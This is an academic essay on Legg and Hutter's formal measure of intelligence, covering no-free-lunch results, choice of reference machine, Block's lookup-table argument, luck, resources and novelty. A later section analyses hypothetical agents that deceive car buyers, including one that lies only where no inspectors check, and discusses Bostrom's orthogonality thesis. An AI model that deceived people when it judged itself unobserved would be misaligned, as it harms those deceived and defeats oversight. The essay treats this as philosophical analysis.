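Unequal weights may allow favouritism, but equal weights are impossible for infinitely many environments. We could weight a finite set equally, but *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorems showed in 1997 that all algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible optimisation problems.

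Suppose an unknown rule assigns each whole number from 0 to 18 a number in the same range. We learn that it assigns 4, 8 and 11 to themselves, and we have to guess what it assigns to 0. Most people would guess 0. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, calculate that about 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and that equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers. If all the rules count equally, every guess has a 1 in 19 chance of being right, whatever method produced it.

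Ebtekar and colleagues point out that predicting the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning problem, so the same counting applies to the argument that simple rules will work because they have worked in the past. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population has a fixed rule and survives each day only if its rule gives the right answer to that day's question. If every rule was equally common at the start, the creatures that survive the first three days still do no better than chance on the fourth.

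Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorem to argue against the idea of general intelligence. They classify Legg and Hutter's definition as not feasible, arguing that an agent that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. Legg and Hutter had already replied to an earlier critic that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because the theorem assumes equal weights and their measure uses unequal ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) likewise states the theorem for a uniform distribution, and contrasts this with Occam's razor, which gives simple hypotheses more weight.

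The argument about energy seems to fail for the same reason. With unequal weights, an agent can concentrate on the environments that count most. A scale can also rank agents even if none of them can reach its top.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objects that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but it is a shortcoming only if all those problems matter equally. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* suggests more modestly that intelligence is suited to worlds with regularities and is a disadvantage in completely irregular ones.

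Hibbard proved a similar theorem for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure. In this version, each environment is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and all machines of the same size have equal weight. Hibbard also required that a machine never return to an earlier state. Under these conditions, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, the best planner and an agent that acts at random both score 0.5.

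The proof pairs machines that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. The agent can be in that state only once, so it cannot determine from earlier observations which machine of the pair it is interacting with.

The ban on repeated states is essential, because experience can help when the same situation recurs, even with equal weights. Suppose there are two buttons, each of which always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0, and the four possible combinations have equal weight. An agent that presses the same button again after a reward of 1 and otherwise switches averages 0.75 in the second round, while an agent that presses at random averages 0.5.

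Hibbard considers the ban on repeated states realistic, since the second law of thermodynamics means that the universe never returns to exactly the same state. People can still learn from experience because new situations resemble earlier ones. If states never repeat and all environments have equal weight, such learning is impossible, because similar situations are no more likely than different ones to have similar outcomes. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure has to favour environments in which past experience helps predict the future.

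Legg and Hutter's weights usually tell agents apart, but their formula does not guarantee it. Leike and Hutter constructed a reference machine on which all agents tie, provided that rewards stop counting after some fixed round. Every program on this machine begins with a key that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. The machine gives every key the same weight, so the agent's choice of actions makes no difference on average. Unequal weights are necessary for telling agents apart in a case like Hibbard's, but they are not sufficient.

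### Do simple environments deserve more weight?

The weights are open to question even on an ordinary machine. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. An agent could therefore do very badly in almost all environments with little effect on its score.

Some unevenness in the weighting is unavoidable, because if infinitely many weights add up to a finite total, a finite number of environments must carry nearly all of it. The designer of a measure can only choose which environments those are, and Legg and Hutter chose the simple ones.

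Hibbard doubts that shorter programs should get more weight. A short program is a good way to explain what an agent has observed. In the measure, however, the programs are the environments that test the agent, and longer programs tend to be harder tests, so there is a case for giving them more weight. Hibbard also notes that a few lucky early actions in simple environments may add more to an agent's score than good decisions in very difficult ones.

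In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject Occam's razor. They argue that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it in very different ways. They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Science finds simplicity and complexity side by side, as when particles form planets and cells form mammals. They accept that machine learning researchers have practical reasons to prefer simple models, such as limiting computation, but these reasons do not depend on the truth being simple.

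The weights may be useful without being probabilities. Dominitz and Manski's objection is strong if Legg and Hutter meant 2^(−K) as the chance that an agent will actually face an environment. It is weaker if the weights only specify what a test should reward, but then we need some other reason to think a test with these weights measures intelligence.

### Looking for a natural machine

The machines in these proofs were designed to produce strange results, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. An obvious reply is to allow only natural machines. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the reference machine's complexity, and expected that switching between simple machines would have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents.

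There is little experimental evidence for this. Legg and Veness were somewhat encouraged that BF was the first and only reference machine they tried. But they described their result as only one data point, and the modified versions of BF they also tested may well share its biases.

It is also hard to say what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter describe Müller's 2010 attempt, which was based on how easily universal machines can simulate one another. The idea was to move at random from machine to machine, with a move being more likely when the translator between the two machines is short. If the share of time spent on each machine settled down, machines with a larger share could count as more natural. Müller found that no such stable distribution exists.

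Another idea is to pick one machine as a standard and accept others only if short translators exist in both directions. This doesn't reliably exclude the dogmatic machine. With the 1% share in the example above, a 7-bit translator lets the dogmatic machine run programs written for the ordinary one. The translator in the other direction has to describe the dogmatic machine's habit, but "do nothing" can be described very briefly. Leike and Hutter also point out that somebody still has to choose the standard, so the original problem of choosing a machine remains.

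*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) observes that choosing a reference machine is equivalent to choosing a scheme for encoding other machines as strings of symbols. It suggests that we may find it easier to agree on a natural code than on a natural machine. Even if that is true, anyone arguing for a particular code would still have to explain why that code is a good guide to intelligence.

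Ebtekar and colleagues drop the search for an absolute measure of simplicity. They note that any set of starting probabilities can be described as a preference for simplicity in some language. They propose measuring how accessible something is from an observer's "information vantage point", which is everything the observer can already access. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but anyone with a copy can point to it in three words. Their reference machine can look up all the observer's information, including any programming languages the observer knows.

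They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than one based on this machine only if its code contains additional information about the data. For prediction, this largely removes the worry about having chosen the wrong machine. The result does not carry over to scores for agents, because the dogmatic prior works by stopping an agent from exploring, and predictors never need to explore. Using this machine would also make an agent's score relative to an observer. Someone in 1960 had different information from someone today, so the two would give environments different weights.

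### Comparing agents without a weighted sum

Without weights, the most cautious way to compare agents is to call one better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that if we include all computable environments, no agent is ever better than another in this sense, so this method cannot rank them. For any two agents that can behave differently, there is a point where they first choose different actions. One computable environment leads both agents to that point, then gives one of them the maximum reward forever and the other nothing. Another environment does the reverse, so neither agent does at least as well as the other in both.

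Dominitz and Manski discuss two standard methods from decision theory that do give rankings. Maximin judges each option by its worst result. Minimax regret judges it by its largest regret, which is the gap between its result and the best available result in the same situation. We can apply both to the three-environment example:

- Under maximin, the generalist wins, because its worst reward is 0.1 and the specialist's is 0.
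- Under minimax regret, the specialist wins. Its largest regret is 0.6, in the first environment, while the generalist's is 0.9, in the third.

Suppose we add a third agent that earns 1 in the first environment and nothing elsewhere. The specialist's largest regret rises to 1, and the generalist now wins under minimax regret too, even though neither of them has changed. This is awkward for a measure that is supposed to give each agent an absolute score.

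Both methods also fail when we include every computable environment. One environment never gives any reward, so every agent has the same worst result. For any agent that doesn't act at random, there is also an environment that gives it nothing if it takes the first action it would choose, and the maximum reward if it takes any other. The largest regret of every such agent is therefore 1.

These methods need a limited set of environments, and Dominitz and Manski stress that the choice of set can change the decision considerably. They see intelligence largely as the ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities. They admit that this moves the vagueness from "intelligence" to words such as "realistic".

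Alexander proposes an election instead, in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with a finite number of voters, no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet two reasonable conditions unless a single voter always decides the result. The conditions are that a unanimous preference must prevail, and that the result between two candidates must depend only on how voters rank those two. With infinitely many voters, some methods meet both conditions without such a voter.

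Alexander's method uses a free ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of environments count as a majority in a vote. For any set, either that set or the set of all other environments is a majority, and no finite set is. This reverses the problem with simple environments, since an agent could fail in every environment with a complexity of 100 bits or less without affecting the result.

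However, mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can give an explicit example of one. Different ultrafilters also produce different winners. If one agent does better in all the even-numbered environments on a list and another does better in all the odd-numbered ones, some ultrafilters favour the first agent and others the second. Alexander presents this as an advantage, because different ultrafilters may correspond to different kinds of intelligence. But we still have to choose an ultrafilter, just as we had to choose weights.

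### Choosing environments like our world

Hibbard recommends environments that resemble the physical world, written as programs in an ordinary programming language, with actions and observations expressed as numbers. In short programs of this kind, a small change in the agent's actions usually changes the outcome only slightly, so the agent can learn from similar cases. Upper and lower limits on program length would keep the number of environments finite and prevent one very short program from dominating the score.

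This proposal seems the most promising of the replies because it gives a reason for the weights. If we want to know how well agents cope with the world, we should test them in environments that resemble it. But under this proposal computation alone cannot determine the measure, because somebody has to decide which features of the world to include. Hibbard accepts that any definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions people have formed by using their minds in this world.

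*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that any claim about general intelligence has to state which tasks it covers and how likely each one is. It also proves that an arbitrarily small change in these probabilities can make a system stop counting as generally intelligent. This can happen because the paper's definition of general intelligence uses pass marks, and a small change can push a system from just above a pass mark to just below it. Average scores are more stable. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the total weight from some environments to others changes an agent's average by at most 0.01.

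Small mistakes about what the world is like should therefore distort an average score only slightly. Larger disagreements could distort it more, and they are likely because the world an agent faces depends on where people use the agent and which other agents it meets there.

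## Agents that succeed without reasoning

An agent could earn a high score without reasoning, even if everyone agreed on which environments to include and how to weight them. It could store the answers, consist of separate programs for the tasks in the test, get lucky, or have more money or strength than its rivals. The score is a false positive if we take it as evidence of a cognitive capability the agent doesn't have.

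### A machine that looks everything up

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Ned Block. His paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) criticises the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Judges can be gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a 200-line program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his own secretary wanted to be alone with it. Block therefore defined conversational intelligence without relying on a judge, as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. He chose "capacity" over "disposition" because an intelligent person who is paralysed, or who prefers to act stupid, may not be disposed to reply sensibly.

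His argument against even this improved version runs as follows:

1. There is a finite number of conversations that people could type in an hour, because a language has a finite number of words.
2. A large and clever team with enough time could in principle list every conversation in which one party's replies all make sense.
3. A very simple machine could use the list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further remark, it keeps only the conversations that match everything so far.
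4. This machine would reply sensibly to whatever anyone typed, so it has the capacity in question.
5. All it does is search a list, so it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence. It also matters how an agent produces its replies.

The argument also applies beyond conversation. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and pass on grids of black and white dots. Only finitely many sequences of these grids can occur in a given time, so a team could list a sensible action for each sequence and install the list in a robot.

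Legg and Hutter's agents receive their signals from a finite list, so the argument applies to them directly. AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Because total reward in each environment has an upper limit, AIXI earns all but an arbitrarily small part of that score within some finite number of rounds. A table of AIXI's actions for every possible history up to that round would score almost as much. It would even appear to learn from experience, because it has a separate entry for each history.

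Legg and Hutter accept that their measure, like any test that considers only behaviour, is open to the objection that an agent could score well without reasoning. They reply that an agent with a very high score can, by definition, succeed in a huge range of environments, and they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large lookup table. Likewise, understanding matters to them only if it affects performance.

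This is a good reply if we want to know what a machine can do for us. But anyone who gives it concedes that an agent could succeed without reasoning, and therefore that success doesn't show reasoning.

### How big the table would be

Block estimates the size of the list from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

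A smaller machine would store one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's 50 sentences would then create branches, but there would still be 10^750 of them. If each branch took up one atom, the machine would run out of atoms at the judge's sixth sentence. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber reached a similar conclusion from physics. His paper *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports that a memorising machine could pass a Turing Test of no more than a few seconds, because of limits on how much information space and time can hold and transmit.

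Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also suggests ways to shrink the machine. The conversation could be in Basic English, which has 850 words. The machine could be designed to do only as well as ordinary people, who get bored and misread things, and it could combine a small table with tricks like Weizenbaum's.

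The computer scientist Drew McDermott objects to this last move in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), arguing that the table must be exhaustive and not rely on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". He seems right, because a trick that handles many different remarks is already a general rule, and if a machine has enough good rules, it is no longer obvious that it isn't thinking.

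The possibility of a lookup table that succeeds without reasoning is enough to refute the claim that intelligence simply is success. It is a much weaker argument against inferring intelligence from a real machine's success. A machine that copes with an hour of unpredictable conversation can't be using a complete table, because no such table would fit in the universe. We can be much less sure of this when a test is short or predictable, since a machine of ordinary size could store the answers.

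### Who did the reasoning

Programmers had to fill the table in advance, so if the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it first, and Block gives that programmer the credit. But he thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence even though people designed it, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to the parents who raised it.

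He compares the table to a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other. Using a method he read about in a comic book, Jones copies each grandmaster's moves on the other board. This guarantees him either two draws or a win and a loss, an excellent result against grandmasters, but the grandmasters are really playing each other.

A wider range of tests would expose Jones, who could not manage with only one opponent. This supports Legg and Hutter's emphasis on breadth, because success that relies on someone else's reasoning often fails when conditions change. A complete table would still succeed, because its makers have already considered every condition. Its score is evidence of reasoning by its makers rather than by the table.

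However, Block would consider the machine just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced the same table and nobody had done the reasoning. He bases this judgment on the simplicity of the machine's processing, not on whether the reasoning was borrowed.

McDermott sets two further conditions for the thought experiment. The replies must not come from sentient beings acting them out, and we must leave open the possibility that scientists will develop a computational model of the human mind. With such a model, someone could fill the table by running it on every possible conversation. If we think the model reasons, then the reasoning happened before the test, and the table is a record of it. It still seems odd to credit the table with reasoning, just as it would be odd to call a book of chess endgames a chess player because a strong program worked out every line in it.

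### Bundles of special-purpose programs

A bundle of special-purpose programs can also get a misleading score, and it is more realistic than a table because it needs far less storage. Legg and Hutter describe a computer with separate programs for finding patterns in shapes, continuing number sequences, solving verbal analogies and writing poems on a given subject. It might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless for anything else. They use this example to argue against "psychometric AI", an approach under which an agent counts as intelligent if it excels at all the established tests of human intelligence.

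The worry goes back to Descartes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Test* entry recounts that he called reason "a universal instrument" and thought a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action. He considered it practically impossible for a machine to have enough of these arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life.

IQ tests work better on people because people aren't built from programs for answering IQ questions, and because their mental abilities are correlated. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, put the average correlation between different cognitive abilities at about 0.45 to 0.50. With a correlation of 0.5, someone who does better than about 98% of people on one test can expect to do better than about 84% on another. We can't make this kind of prediction for a bundle of programs. Its builders chose which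 tasks to cover, so we can't tell from its score on questions about shapes how well it would plan a journey.

The tests can also mislead us about people who have practised for them. For example, a digit test measures general memory only in people who haven't trained for it. A typical adult can repeat a list of about seven digits, but Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who reached 68 and 82 after about 250 hours of training, and one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. Such gains hardly transfer to other tasks. In a different study, people who trained their memory for digits did not even improve their memory for letters.

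The bundle's high IQ is a false positive for general ability, although a program that continues number sequences it has never seen before does have that narrow capability. Legg and Hutter's full measure would give the bundle a low score for the same reason it would give Deep Blue one. Tests that cover only a few kinds of task can produce such false positives, especially if the builders know which kinds.

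### Luck

In Legg and Hutter's game with twenty $10 notes, where "yes" wins each note but is fatal on the thirteenth, the worse player may get the better result. Their measure deals with such cases by averaging over many environments. Let us say that each note is worth 0.05 and counts only if the player leaves alive. We can then compare a sensible player who always says "yes" with a dim one who tosses a coin each time:

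| Version of the game | Sensible player | Dim player |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "Yes" is fatal on the thirteenth note | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The dim player does better in the deadly game, but a program for that game must specify the fatal round and answer. If this takes 10 extra bits, the deadly game has only 1/1,024 of the harmless game's weight. After weighting, the dim player's advantage in the deadly game is about 2,000 times smaller than its disadvantage in the harmless one. In another game of about the same complexity, "no" is fatal and the sensible player survives.

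Luck is more of a problem in real tests, which use a limited number of tasks. If 1,000 agents answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, there is about a 62% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. Someone who reports only that agent's result has made a guesser look capable by selecting it. Ten new questions would probably show that it was guessing, because on average it would get five right.

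Asking new questions would not expose Block's accidental table. The table came into existence by luck, but its answers don't depend on further luck, so it would do just as well on the new questions.

### Money, strength and charisma

A different objection is that resources can help people achieve their goals across a wide range of environments. A billion dollars would have helped almost anyone, in any job or country, achieve most of their goals at any time between 1900 and 2020, yet nobody thinks that having the money is a form of intelligence.

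One could answer that intelligence helps in an even wider range of environments than money, since US dollars would have been useless in 1600. But the definition requires only "a wide range", not the widest possible one. Some of what people count as intelligence is also useful less often than money, such as knowing when every US president was born and died, if we include factual knowledge.

Defenders of the definition have a better answer, which is that money is part of the state of the world, so in the formal measure it belongs to the environment. An agent brings only its way of choosing actions to every environment. If two people play the coin game by the same rule but one can afford to bet ten times as much, the richer player will win more money. But formally, the low-stakes and high-stakes games are two environments, and the players would do equally well in each, so they get the same score.

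Critics respond that charisma and physical strength seem to belong to a person just as much as intelligence does, because all three depend on the person's body. The formal measure separates them, though not quite as everyday language would. It treats strength as part of the environment, because an algorithm can't be physically strong, but it does count some of what we call charisma, because an algorithm can have social skills built in or learn them quickly. This seems reasonable, since working out what to say to people takes thought, unlike having a pleasant voice.

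The formula therefore avoids the objection, as does John McCarthy's restriction to "the computational part" of achieving goals, but the one-sentence definition does not.

Anyone who tests real agents still has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins. Bodies, senses and motivation raise the same problem in comparisons between species. Computing power is especially hard to classify. A faster laptop is a resource for its owner, but it can be part of what chooses a program's actions. In that case, any better choices that the extra speed makes possible raise the program's score under the formula.

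### Do people care how an agent works?

Block's argument requires us to agree that a machine that only looks things up is not intelligent. Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, investigated whether people look beyond behaviour when they judge agents. In their two main experiments, they taught 598 participants a simple programming language for steering a robot through a maze. About 60% of the participants had never programmed, but they got about 95% of the practice questions right.

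Participants then watched pairs of programs run on the same maze, with the code visible, and chose the better program. The two programs in a pair differed in one of three properties and were equal, or nearly equal, in the other two:

- Action efficiency: how few steps the robot takes to reach its goal.
- Representation efficiency: how few blocks of code the program contains.
- Generalization: what share of a large set of randomly generated mazes the program can solve.

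The first experiment had 198 participants. The second had 400, of whom Bigelow and Ullman analysed 323 after excluding people who failed checks or went too fast. Half of the 400 were asked which program "solves more mazes" rather than which was better. The table gives the share of choices that went to the program with fewer steps, less code or wider success, which would be 50% if participants were guessing.

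| Difference between the programs | Experiment 1, "better" | Experiment 2, "better" | Experiment 2, "solves more mazes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer steps | 96% | 88% | 60% |
| Less code | 89% | 66% | 44% |
| Wider success | 62% | 62% | 63% |

Bigelow and Ullman conclude that people are "intuitive cognitivists", who care about the algorithm as well as the behaviour. But the participants' preference for wider success is not really evidence against Legg and Hutter. A program that solves more mazes also does better by Legg and Hutter's standard, and participants may have read the code to predict how it would perform on mazes they hadn't seen. The preference was also modest, and participants did no better when told to look for wider success, so they may have found it hard to judge from the code.

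The preference for shorter code is better evidence for Block, because the programs in those pairs performed equally well. But the preference was much weaker in the second experiment, which used 20 pairs for each property instead of three. The longer program also usually contained obviously redundant code, so participants may simply have disliked clumsy programming. And they were choosing the better program, which need not be the more intelligent one. A follow-up study with 300 people used the word "agents" instead of "programs" and found similar preferences for shorter code and wider success, but it doesn't show whether participants were judging intelligence.

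### Charging for memory and computation

One of the best programs in these experiments uses only five blocks to make the robot follow the wall, and it solves more than 90% of the mazes. A program that stored a separate route for every maze would be enormous, since even a ten-by-ten grid allows about 10^30 layouts. One obvious repair to the definition is therefore to penalise agents for the memory and computation they use. Aaronson (2011) argues more generally that computational efficiency matters to philosophy, including the debate about AI.

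Block considers a version that he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It says that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly in a way that averts an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work by, say, ten. He has several replies:

- The repair concedes his main point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the agent.
- If an agent only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a smaller version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since our brains may only postpone it.
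- A computer that simulated every particle in your body would reply just as you would, without any explosion. He thinks that this computer is arguably not intelligent either.

The simulation is a less convincing counterexample than the table because a simulation of your brain would at least reproduce the steps you take to reach an answer, whereas the table contains only the answer. Block admits that his case for the simulation is incomplete.

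Legg and Hutter reject resource limits on agents as "either superfluous, or wrong". If such limits are unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to them. If they are not, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computation, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter prefer to treat the amount of intelligence per unit of computation as a separate quantity. Levin's measure of complexity counts running time only for environments, so it would not penalise an agent for using a huge table.

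A penalty also requires deciding how much memory counts as equal to a given amount of success. Bigelow and Ullman faced the same problem on a small scale when they showed participants some pairs of programs in which one property favoured one program and another property favoured the other. They did not analyse these choices because they had no way to tell how many blocks of code were equivalent to one step of the robot.

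An agent's memory size may be more useful as evidence of how it succeeds than as a reason to penalize it. Suppose a test draws its questions at random from a trillion yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". An agent with one gigabyte of memory could individually store 8 billion one-bit answers, or 0.8% of the total, and would score about 50.4% if it guessed the rest. If an agent of that size scores 90%, it must be exploiting some regularity in the questions. Legg and Hutter mention a similar proposal by David Dowe, that the Turing Test should also require the machine to have a compressed representation of the subject. Neither approach can show whether the agent discovered the regularities or its builders put them in.

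### Requiring novel goals

Gignac and Szodorai address the problem differently, by defining human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perceptual and cognitive processes. They define artificial intelligence the same way, except that the system uses computational algorithms. To measure either, they recommend standardised tasks that are new to the test-taker and have objectively correct answers. They criticise Legg and Hutter for not stating that the goals must be novel, that intelligence is a maximal capacity, or what kind of process must produce the success.

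The word "maximal" distinguishes capability from propensity. Some people do well on tests but don't use their abilities much in daily life, and the correlation between intelligence and typical intellectual engagement is only about 0.45. Novelty separates intelligence from achievement, which people gain through instruction and practice. Students who pass a bar exam have studied for it, so their results don't purely measure intelligence. Similarly, Gignac and Szodorai judged that the AI systems of 2024 had shown achievement and perhaps expertise more than intelligence, because developers often train them on material that the tests cover.

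The definition handles several of the problem cases well. A bundle of programs for IQ questions or a table of ordinary size would fail on tasks its builders had not foreseen. Money and physical strength don't count, because they are neither cognitive processes nor algorithms.

The definition less clearly excludes Block's machine. Gignac and Szodorai count any set of rules or procedures that a computer uses to solve a problem as an algorithm, and searching a list is one, so only the requirement of novelty could exclude the machine. We could say that no remark is novel to a machine that already has a reply to every remark, but to know that a machine has these replies, we would need to look inside it or find out how it was made.

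If the goals have to be novel, an agent's intelligence depends on its past as well as on how it would behave. Two agents that would always behave alike could then differ in intelligence, which is impossible on Legg and Hutter's measure. Block similarly thought that we can distinguish a machine's own intelligence from that of its programmers only if we consider where its behaviour came from.

Novelty is also a matter of degree. To a chess player, a game with different rules is newer than a chess position they have never seen. Gignac and Szodorai write that, ideally, test-takers would not even know what type of question to expect. Testers can get closer to this by writing the tasks after the agent is finished, but agents built at different times may then need different tests, which makes their scores harder to compare.

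## Whether cunning is a form of intelligence

Cunning is skill at getting results by deceiving others, exploiting them or evading rules. If it is a form of intelligence, a measure of intelligence should reward it. But a good swindler's score may come partly from a willingness to lie, even if the swindler, unlike a lookup table, understands a great deal. If cunning is partly something other than intelligence, goal achievement measures more than cognitive capability.

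### The argument from cunning

The objection to Legg and Hutter's measure runs as follows:

1. The measure counts only how much reward an agent collects.
2. In some environments, deceit and exploitation earn reward that honest conduct does not.
3. A swindler can therefore outscore an honest agent that understands the world equally well.
4. If two agents with the same understanding get different scores, the score does not measure cognitive capability alone.

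The first step is true by definition. An environment can penalize lying, but then the penalty is part of the reward, and a lie that nobody punishes doesn't reduce an agent's reward.

The second step is true of some environments, though experiments would have to show how often antisocial conduct helps an agent in practice. It has less force against the full formal measure than against real tests. An agent can deceive only someone who has beliefs, and a program that simulates a customer with beliefs is much longer than one that rewards an agent for alternating between two buttons. If simulating the customer takes 100 extra bits, the environment's weight falls by a factor of about 10^30. Scruples about lying make no difference in environments with nobody to lie to, so the swindler and the honest agent would probably get almost the same universal intelligence score, while a test made up of sales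 and negotiations could give them very different scores.

To see how the third step works, suppose three agents sell used cars in three markets. One always tells customers about a car's faults, one always hides them, and one hides them only when it expects to get away with it.

| Market | Always honest | Always lies | Lies when it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers ignore what sellers say | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
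| Nobody checks what sellers say | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Inspectors fine liars | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The opportunist leads both the habitual liar and the honest agent by 0.13, but for different reasons. It beats the liar because it worked out which market has inspectors, which takes thought. The honest agent may have worked this out too and earn less only because it will not use that knowledge.

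A defender of the measure could reply that the honest agent is not failing, because it wants both to sell cars and to tell the truth, and it may do both as well as anyone could. But Legg and Hutter score every agent on reward alone, so the score depends on what the agent wants as well as what it can do. The argument therefore seems to succeed, although the distortion is probably small in the full formal measure.

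### How much thought deception takes

The argument assumes that the swindler and the honest agent have equal understanding. One might doubt this, because lying well often takes more thought than telling the truth. A liar has to keep track of what other people believe, what they might find out, and which story they have already heard.

The psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed a similar idea in the 1980s, the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. It holds that monkeys and apes evolved their intelligence largely to cope with the other animals in their group. An animal that outwits its companions gets more food and more mates, which favours companions that are harder to outwit. Byrne and Whiten described a young baboon that watched an adult dig up a root, looked around and screamed. His mother chased the adult away, and he ate the root.

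If the baboon screamed because he expected his mother to think he was under attack, he was reasoning about another animal's beliefs. But he may only have learnt that screaming near an adult with food usually gets him the food. Legg and Hutter's table-builder, which tracks the average reward for each action in each situation, could learn this too.

Some deception takes hardly any thought. Someone who emails the same false story to a million people and gets one reply per 100,000 has found ten potential victims without understanding any of them.

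Successful deception is therefore good evidence of capability only if we can rule out cruder explanations. Detectives and novelists, like deceivers, reason about false beliefs, and a person who never lies can be very good at such reasoning. Despite its name, the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis also covers cooperation, since an animal has to understand its companions to choose good allies. Cunning seems to combine the capability to reason about other minds with a propensity to use it against them.

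### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle draws a related distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to do whatever leads to "the mark we have set before ourselves". It deserves praise if the mark is noble and is "mere smartness" if the mark is bad. The contrast is plainer in another translation, *Book 6*, where people call both the prudent and the ruthless clever. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and the right ends, and Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

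Aristotle also considers a bad man who calculates correctly how to get what he wants. The man has deliberated well in the sense that his reasoning achieves his aim, but what he gets is a great evil, so in another sense he has not. Aristotle's solution is to distinguish deliberating well with reference to a particular end from deliberating well without qualification. Legg and Hutter's measure assesses success relative to given ends, so it comes close to measuring cleverness, and a swindler's high score would not be a mistake about how clever he is.

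Aristotle thinks the bad man is mistaken about something, so this is more than a choice of words. Practical reasoning starts from a premise about what is best, and wickedness "causes us to be deceived about the starting-points of action". On this view, the swindler has a cognitive fault that we could never detect by counting the goals he reaches. But the view requires that there are truths about what is best and that bad people fail to see them, and a swindler might know that fraud is wrong and not care.

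Aristotle says that children and animals can have naturally good dispositions, but that these dispositions do harm without reason to guide them, just as a strong body that cannot see may fall badly. If someone can have either good dispositions or good reasoning without the other, it makes sense to assess them separately.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) makes a similar division for AI systems. It treats intelligence as pursuing a given goal as well as possible, and wisdom as considering whether the goal is worth pursuing. It concedes that wisdom is currently harder to measure, because researchers have benchmarks for intelligence but at best individual cases for wisdom.

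The psychologist Robert Sternberg instead includes some of this in his definition of intelligence. According to Chen, he holds that all intelligent behaviour contributes in some way to biological adaptation. His concept of "adaptive intelligence" concerns how people use their abilities to help humanity survive and flourish, so a brilliant fraudster who ruins thousands of people would not rate highly.

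Sternberg's concept captures something important, since a species could be full of people with high IQs and still destroy the conditions it lives in. But it is awkward as a measure of cognitive capability. If one chemist worked out how to make a poison and another how to make its antidote, using equally good reasoning, we would have to know what they did with their discoveries before comparing their intelligence. It would also be hard to investigate whether intelligent people behave better than others, because the definition would partly determine the answer.

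### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) presents the opposite view, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so the thesis is about cleverness in Aristotle's sense.

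Bostrom illustrates the distinction with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Bostrom adds that there may even be moral facts that every fully rational agent would act on. A superb planner could still lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp them, much like Aristotle's clever bad man.

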